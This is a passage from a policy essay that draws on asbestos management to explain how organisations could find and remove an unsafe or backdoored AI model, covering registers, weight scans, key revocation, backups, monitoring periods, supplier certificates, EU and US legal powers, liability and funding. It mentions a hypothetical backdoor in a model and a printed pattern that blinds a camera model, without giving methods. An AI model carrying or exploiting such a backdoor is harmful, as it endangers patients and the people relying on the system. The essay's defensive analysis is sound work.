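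The analyst should have no stake in passing the job. A contractor who fails has to pay for another cleaning and may be late for the next contract, so an analyst hired by the contractor could lose future work by being strict. HSE therefore advises building owners to hire the analyst themselves. The certificate covers only the area and materials in the plan, and asbestos elsewhere in the building stays on the register.

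### The same four stages for a model

Suppose LetterWell's supplier has replaced discharge-writer, the model derived from Tern-8B, and the hospital wants to confirm that it is gone.

The first check uses the register. Each entry for the old model should be marked as removed, isolated or exempt, with a date and the name of whoever did the work. If any entry lacks a result, the job is unfinished. The Pentagon's 90% figure would have been far more informative if such a list had supported it, even if the public saw only the totals.

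The engineer first scans the servers for files whose hashes match discharge-writer or Tern-8B. The engineer then compares the weights of any other models with Tern-8B's, in case somebody has saved the old model in another format or the supplier has unknowingly chosen a replacement that also descends from Tern-8B. The engineer should also search the settings for the old model's name, aliases that could lead to it, and rules about what to use if the new model fails.

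If the old model ran on a provider's servers, there would be no file to find. Programs that call a hosted model send a key, a kind of password, with each request. The hospital can ask the provider to revoke every key that gave access to the unsafe model. Any forgotten program will then get an error instead of an answer, and the provider's list of refused requests will show which keys are still in use. Few other checks both cut off access to the old model and find its remaining users. It is best to revoke the keys when engineers are on duty, since something important may stop working.

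The equivalent of brushing the surfaces is to make the system do everything it might do. The engineer has LetterWell draft each kind of letter, restarts the server, runs the month-end jobs, and disables the new model to see what takes over. Meanwhile, a monitoring program records which model files the software loads and which servers it contacts. The pass mark is stricter than for air, because even one request to the old model means that some part of the system still depends on it.

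Traffic logs may not show whether the Pentagon has stopped using Claude. A partner's platform ran Claude Gov and could also run its replacement, so the server's address might stay the same after the switch. In that case, only the platform's own record of which model answered each request would show the change.

For the final assessment, the hospital reconnects LetterWell to its other systems, restores any permissions it had cut, and repeats the scan. Engineers often make temporary copies while they work, such as a backup of the old version in case the new one fails, and they should delete these before closing the job.

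### Backups and old images

Unlike asbestos sent to a landfill, a deleted model can come back, because organisations save copies of their systems in case something goes wrong. The old model may still be in a backup (a saved copy of files or of a whole disk) or in an image (a template, containing a program and everything it needs, from which engineers set up new machines).

Suppose the hospital deletes discharge-writer on 1 March. If it keeps each nightly backup for 90 days, the last one containing the model expires on 29 May. But if it also keeps yearly archives for seven years, a copy made the previous December will outlast the nightly backups by more than six years. An engineer could also unintentionally bring the old model back by starting a new server from last year's image.

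Organisations are most likely to restore a backup when they have the least time for checks. After a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, staff want the systems running again quickly and may choose the newest copy made before the attack. That copy could predate the removal and still contain the component.

Deleting the model from every backup is often impractical. Many backup systems deliberately prevent anyone from changing old copies, so that an attacker can't destroy them too, and the hospital may have a legal duty to keep the records stored beside the model. It is better to leave the backups alone and control what happens when somebody uses them. The register should list the backups that contain the model and when they expire. The restore procedure should keep a recovered machine off the network until a scan has found and deleted the old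 files. Images are easier, since engineers can build new ones without the model and delete the old ones.

Some copies may remain because people want to keep them. Air Force Times reported that when the Pentagon's ban began, officials and contractors were debating whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly if the government reversed its decision. Keeping that option open was reasonable while the courts were still deciding. But a removal that somebody can undo in an afternoon leaves settings, keys or files behind, and the register should describe it as isolation.

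Somebody should also keep one copy of an unsafe model, because tests that compare weights or answers need the original. The copy should be on a machine with no network connection, and a named person should be responsible for it.

### How long to keep checking

A single clean scan shows only the system's state on that day. Suppose one forgotten program still calls the old model at random times, on average once every 30 days. The chance that it makes no call in *t* days is e^(−*t*/30).

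| Days of watching | Chance of missing the program |
|---|---|
| 7 | 79% |
| 30 | 37% |
| 60 | 14% |
| 90 | 5% |

A week of clean logs therefore provides almost no evidence about rare uses, and even a month would miss more than a third of such programs. Ninety days is a sensible minimum. Monitoring in spring won't reveal a program that runs only when the hospital closes its accounts in December, so an engineer has to run that program by hand or keep it on the register as unchecked.

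The hospital should also repeat the scan after each major update and each restored backup, since these are most likely to bring the model back. It needs to search only for the known hashes and the old provider's address, rather than repeat the whole clearance, so the scan takes little effort and can run automatically.

None of these checks covers people who use the model elsewhere. An unnamed US official told Vincent about paying for Claude at home and doing in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official may have meant private work. But if staff did take official work home, the Pentagon's traffic logs would show Claude use falling when some of it had only moved to computers the logs don't cover.

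### Certificates, owners' tests and outsiders' tests

The Pentagon relied heavily on contractors to report on themselves. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, reports that different offices, sometimes within the same agency, sent contractors different questions with different deadlines. One form was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably tick either box. Large contractors then wrote their own versions for their suppliers, so a small company could receive several incompatible certificates in one week.

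Some of these forms let the supplier choose between only two statements. It could certify that a comprehensive audit of its own systems and its suppliers had confirmed the absence of Anthropic's products, or it could report that it had found some and attach a plan for removing them. A company that had found nothing in its own systems but was still waiting for answers from two suppliers could not honestly sign either. An asbestos surveyor would write "presumed" for the parts nobody had reached. Removal orders need the same option, because without it they will push honest suppliers to claim more than they know.

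Many of the longer questionnaires ended with a reminder that false statements to the government are a crime. This gives suppliers a reason to search properly, but also to promise as little as possible. Mayer Brown advises clients to state exactly which contracts and systems they checked and to certify nothing more. A narrow certificate is better evidence than a sweeping one, though it may look less reassuring, because the customer can see what remains to be checked.

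| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's certificate | Which models the supplier uses in places the customer cannot inspect, such as its own servers | Use that the supplier does not know about or conceals, and any change after the date of signing |
| Owner's test | Whether the model's files remain on the owner's machines, and which servers the product contacts | Models on suppliers' servers or inside locked devices, and anything the owner would prefer not to find |
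| Outsider's test | The same as the owner's test if the outsider gets full access, with less reason to pass a bad job | Whatever the owner or supplier refuses to open |

An outsider without access can do much less. They can send prompts to the product and compare the answers, though such tests miss some models and raise false alarms. They can also talk to people who use the system, as the BBC did. One reliable person who saw Claude running in Maven would be enough to show that the removal was incomplete, but interviews could not show that Claude was gone, however many people said they had not seen it.

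A certificate and a test work best together because each can cover what the other misses. The hospital can scan its own servers for discharge-writer, but it has to rely on the supplier's certificate for any copy that LetterWell calls elsewhere. It can check part of that certificate, for example by looking for unlisted connections. If it finds one, it should doubt the rest of the certificate too.

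For Maven, the most useful record would be the platform's log of which model answered each request from September onwards, together with the list of exemptions and a scan for installed copies. The system is classified, so the public could not see these. But an examiner with a security clearance could inspect them, provided they came from outside both Palantir and the office that ran the removal. The examiner could then publish a short statement of what they checked, on which dates, and whether Claude was absent, installed but unused, or still answering requests.

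## Who must search, who can order removal and who pays

The Pentagon could make contractors search for Claude because it was their customer. The hospital that uses LetterWell has no such power over the developer of Tern-8B and may never have dealt with it. Unless the law makes someone responsible for searching, each company between the hospital and the developer can wait for another to start.

### The duty holder in asbestos law

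*The Control of Asbestos Regulations 2012* puts Britain's duty to manage asbestos on everyone whose contract or tenancy makes them responsible for any maintenance or repair of a non-domestic building. If no contract or tenancy covers part of the building, the duty falls on whoever controls that part. When several people hold the duty, each person's share depends on how much of the maintenance they are responsible for. For example, if a landlord must repair the roof and a tenant must repair the offices, the landlord manages asbestos in the roof and the tenant manages it in the office walls.

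The duty holder must assess whether asbestos is likely to be present, write a plan, and warn anyone who might disturb it. Everyone else must cooperate, including an architect who still has the old drawings. HSE calls this a duty to manage, and it does not always require a survey. A shopkeeper with no building work planned can instead presume that the walls contain asbestos and warn any builder who comes.

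American law on asbestos in schools places the duty on institutions instead. EPA's *Healthy School Environments* lists public school districts and non-profit private schools as responsible for inspecting for asbestos and preparing management plans. Under EPA's *Asbestos-Containing Materials in Schools Rule*, they can hire contractors but remain responsible for the work. They must also tell parents' and employees' organisations every year that the management plan is available, according to the EPA. A school does not have to be inspected if its architect or project engineer certified in writing that the builders used no asbestos (EPA's *Was my school required to be inspected for asbestos?*).

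The American rule is clearer about who must act, but it covers only schools. The British rule covers nearly every workplace, and because it does not depend on who installed the asbestos, it still works when the manufacturer and the builder have both closed.

### One model and four organisations

Suppose a device maker builds LetterWell into bedside terminals and sells them to the hospital. Tern-8B's developer knows most about the fault. LetterWell's supplier knows that it fine-tuned Tern-8B to make LetterWell, the device maker can update the terminals, and the hospital knows which wards use them. None of the four could find and remove the model alone.

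Under a rule like the British one, the device maker would have to find and replace the model as long as it had a contract to maintain the terminals. The hospital would keep the register and decide which terminals to disconnect in the meantime. LetterWell's supplier and Tern-8B's developer would have to answer questions. When the maintenance contract ended, the whole duty would pass to the hospital.

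This division of work is sensible, but the hospital may be unable to open a locked terminal. The law would also need to require the device maker to hand over the means of inspecting and updating its terminals when it stops maintaining them.

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, as the law firm Cooley notes. The provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, has most of the duties. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, as does a hospital that builds its own high-risk tool from downloaded weights and uses it under its own name.

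### Powers in Europe and the United States

The table lists the main powers as of December 2026. They were created for different purposes, and none covers every place an unsafe model could be.

| Power | Trigger | Who must act | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system breaks the Act's rules | Mainly the provider | Systems that are not high-risk, and most that were on sale before the rules apply |
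| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The provider breaks the rules, or the model poses a serious systemic risk | The model's provider | Copies that other people hold |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A security flaw in a digital product | The manufacturer | Medical devices, cars, and faults that nobody can exploit |
| US medical device recall | The device will probably cause serious harm or death | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | Devices that individual patients own |
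| US vehicle recall | A safety defect | The manufacturer | Cars whose owners ignore the notice |
| US cybersecurity directive | A threat to federal computer systems | Civilian federal agencies | The military, intelligence agencies and everyone outside government |
| US rules on federal AI use | A high-impact use lacks the required safeguards | The agency using the AI | Private companies and lower-impact uses |

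Under the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the organisations using it. If a national authority finds the fault first, it can order the same steps, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. The Act lists emergency triage tools as high-risk, but probably not programs that draft discharge letters.

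These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The Act mostly exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their makers significantly change the design. Because of the delay, another 16 months' worth of stand-alone systems may never be subject to the recall duty.

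Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and to fine a provider that refuses. The July amendments to the AI Act also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The Commission's guidelines generally count a model that writes text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so if Tern-8B's developer used 15 trillion tokens, training took 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7 × 10²³ operations, and Tern-8B would be covered. LetterWell's supplier would become the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its fine-tuning took more than about a third as many operations as the original training, which is very unlikely. The Commission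 would therefore have to turn to Tern-8B's developer. The Act defines a recall for AI systems but not for models, so it is unclear what the developer would have to do about weights that other people have downloaded.

The **Cyber Resilience Act** has required manufacturers since September 2026 to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, even in products they sold years ago. From December 2027 they must also draw up an SBOM for new products and fix flaws in them for a support period, normally at least five years. A backdoor in Tern-8B would count as a flaw because an attacker could exploit it, but a tendency to give bad advice would not.

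The SBOM has to cover only the product's direct components, and the manufacturer has to show it only to the authorities. LetterWell's SBOM could therefore include scribe-core but omit discharge-writer, the model inside it, and the hospital would have no right to see the SBOM.

According to Morgan Lewis, the US FDA has required a software bill of materials (SBOM) with applications for new internet-connected medical devices since March 2023, and may refuse an application if the SBOM is deficient. Other federal rules have become looser. The Commerce Department dropped a plan to make companies file SBOMs under its ban on certain Chinese and Russian vehicle technology. Companies must instead keep evidence that they checked their suppliers, and produce it on request. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew memos that had required software suppliers to vouch for their security practices,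 and left the matter to each agency.

**Recalls.** The FDA can order companies to stop distributing a dangerous medical device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. After offering a hearing, it can extend the order to a recall. It may not recall a device from hospitals if removing it would endanger patients more than leaving it in place. Carmakers must repair safety defects free of charge for 15 years after a vehicle's first sale. A carmaker that files for bankruptcy reorganisation must still make these repairs, and the government can claim for them ahead of many other creditors.

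The Department of Homeland Security can order federal civilian agencies to find and remove a product. In 2017 it gave them 30 days to identify software from the Russian company Kaspersky, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to begin removing it. It could issue a similar order for an unsafe model, though agencies would need a way to recognise models derived from it. A White House memo of April 2025 told agencies to stop any high-impact use of AI that lacked minimum safeguards, such as testing and human oversight, but an agency could comply without knowing which model it used.

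### Whether the bills in Congress would reach existing copies

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used. Those controls apply to new models. The SAFE AI Act would also create a power to issue emergency halting orders, which would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

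The original July text of the third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The bill's sponsors have since split, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised it. Under the July text, a first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

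The order could shut down a hosted model by requiring the developer to stop offering it. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them, such as a cloud company reselling the model. A hospital that had downloaded the weights a year earlier and ran them itself would probably not be acting in concert with the developer, so the order would not bind it.

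The bill defines the unsafe class more broadly than the group of people who must obey an order. An order would cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and models that developers trained on its outputs after the order. But a third party who had already published a fine-tuned version could argue that the order did not bind them. The order would also not cover models trained on those outputs before it was issued, although they could have the same fault. The bill applies only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and Tern-8B would have used less than 1% of that.

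The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, has a similar limit. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the order as directed at the company. Developers cannot switch off downloaded copies, so those that publish their models' weights would find it hard to comply. The bill could prevent future cases but would not help with models already in use.

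The Trump administration also has a framework for checking new models, but it had not published the framework by October, so it was unclear which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

### A publisher that has dissolved

Suppose the company that published Tern-8B closed two years before researchers found the backdoor. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, the Commission's order takes effect only when the government serves it on the developer, which no longer exists. A company that bought the business might count as a successor, but if the founders shut it down, there may be no successor.

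The businesses that built products on Tern-8B still exist, and product law can apply to some of them. Once the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, LetterWell's supplier would have to deal with the backdoor as a security flaw in its own product. But nobody would be legally required to publish an identification test, update the list of derivatives, or warn people running the weights on their own machines, so a public agency would need to do that work.

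### A device past its support period

A warehouse buys security cameras in January 2028, which the manufacturer supports until January 2033. In 2035 researchers find that a printed pattern stops the cameras' model from detecting anyone wearing it. The manufacturer is still in business, but it no longer has to fix new flaws. It must keep old security updates available for at least ten years after issuing them, but none of them fixes this flaw.

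The warehouse would have to isolate or replace the cameras at its own expense. A longer support period would help, but it would raise prices, and some equipment lasts for decades. A cheaper rule would make manufacturers release the signing keys and technical documents when support ends, so that another company could write the update. Manufacturers could fairly object that this would also help attackers, especially if newer products used the same software. They might have to give each product line its own key from the start.

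### A foreign supplier that does not answer

A foreign supplier may stop replying, as the seller of Kasago did during the Ripple20 search. EU law tries to ensure that the authorities can reach someone in the EU. A non-European provider of a high-risk system must appoint a representative there, and importers have to check that it has done so. If the provider ignores an order, the authorities can stop the importer from selling the product.

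But stopping sales does not help a hospital find out which model is inside the machines it already has. The importer may not know either, and a customer who downloads software directly may have no importer to ask. The American vehicle rule is a better approach because it requires companies to collect evidence about their suppliers before anything goes wrong. Similarly, an importer could hold a sealed record of each model's parent models, which the authorities could open if the supplier stopped answering.

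### Making the makers pay

The strongest argument for making manufacturers pay is that they chose the component, earned money from it and could have tested it. In 1973, American courts began holding asbestos manufacturers liable for failing to warn workers. By 2011, about 100 companies had gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos claims, according to the Government Accountability Office.

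The largest asbestos manufacturer, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and its reorganisation became a model for others. The company put money and shares into a trust, and the court directed all present and future asbestos claims to the trust instead of the company. This arrangement suits diseases that appear decades later, because the trust must keep enough for people who are not yet ill. Up to 2010, asbestos trusts paid $17.5 billion on about 3.3 million claims. But the Manville trust has had to cut its payments to about 5% of each claim's agreed value.

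These trusts mainly compensate people who have fallen ill. School districts and cities also sued manufacturers for the cost of removing asbestos from buildings, with mixed results. AI liability laws also focus on harm. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but it is not clear that this would cover a hospital's cost of replacing a model that had not yet hurt anyone.

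The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows up to 25 years for claims over slow-developing injuries. It exempts open-source software supplied outside any business. The exemption is reasonable because a volunteer who gives a model away cannot insure every hospital that uses it. Companies that build commercial products on the model remain liable for those products. If a liable company no longer exists, the Directive lets governments set up compensation schemes, preferably without taxpayers' money.

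### Making owners pay, and the reason not to look

Building owners in Britain usually pay for asbestos work. They benefit from the building and can combine removal with other repairs. The owner of a product that contains an AI model can similarly choose the cheapest time to replace the model, and would have less reason to do so if someone else paid. One objection to making owners pay is that they may never have known the product contained a model.

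A more practical objection is that owners who have to pay for what they find may decide not to search. American law on lead paint has this problem. Sellers of older homes must disclose any lead paint they know about but do not have to test for it, so they can avoid having to disclose it by not testing.

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its products contains an unsafe model. An inspection costs $10,000 and a replacement costs $400,000. If the model is present and isn't removed, it will cause $1 million of expected harm, of which the hospital will bear $200,000 and patients and insurers the rest. Finding the model would also expose the hospital to $300,000 in penalties for having used it.

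| Choice | Hospital's expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do not search | $20,000 |
| Search | $80,000 |
| Search, with no penalties for past use | $50,000 |
| Search, with no penalties and a grant for 80% of the replacement | $18,000 |

The hospital saves money by not searching, even though a search would be worthwhile for everyone taken together. The search would prevent $100,000 of expected harm and cost $50,000, excluding penalties, which only transfer money between parties.

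The usual response is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who search voluntarily and report what they find. The EPA has offered one for environmental violations since the 1990s. It generally waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds the violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

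A safe harbour would help the hospital but would not be enough, because most of the cost of searching comes from the replacement. A grant would make up the difference. A legal duty to search would also work if the expected fine for ignoring it were more than $30,000, which means a fine of more than $300,000 if inspectors checked one hospital in ten. The British asbestos rule imposes such a duty, and a duty holder who neither looks for asbestos nor presumes it is present is already breaking the law.

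A safe harbour for owners who report unsafe models should also leave patients free to claim compensation. Otherwise a hospital that had injured people could avoid paying them by reporting the model first. The safe harbour should also have a deadline, or owners could wait to report until an inspector was about to visit.

### Using public money

Governments can pay when the maker no longer exists and the owner cannot afford the work, and they have good reason to if one trigger could disable every hospital in a region. Public payment also gives owners much less reason to avoid searching. But if makers and owners expect the government to pay, they have less reason to choose models carefully, and owners may delay replacements they would otherwise have paid for. Work can also stall when the government promises to pay and then provides too little, as happened with the replacement of Huawei and ZTE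 equipment.

The US Superfund program cleans up toxic sites with both public and private money. Polluters pay if the government can find them, and taxes on chemical and oil companies help pay for sites where nobody else can. Congress let those taxes lapse in 1995, and general taxpayers covered more of the cost until Congress restored the taxes in 2021 and 2022.

A similar levy on companies that sell AI models could pay to find and remove orphaned ones such as Tern-8B. It would raise money before anyone knew which model was unsafe, whereas the asbestos trusts had to share out what was left of bankrupt companies. Careful developers would object to paying for careless ones. The government could partly meet this objection by charging less to companies that disclose their models' parents and deposit an identification test, since both would make a later search cheaper.
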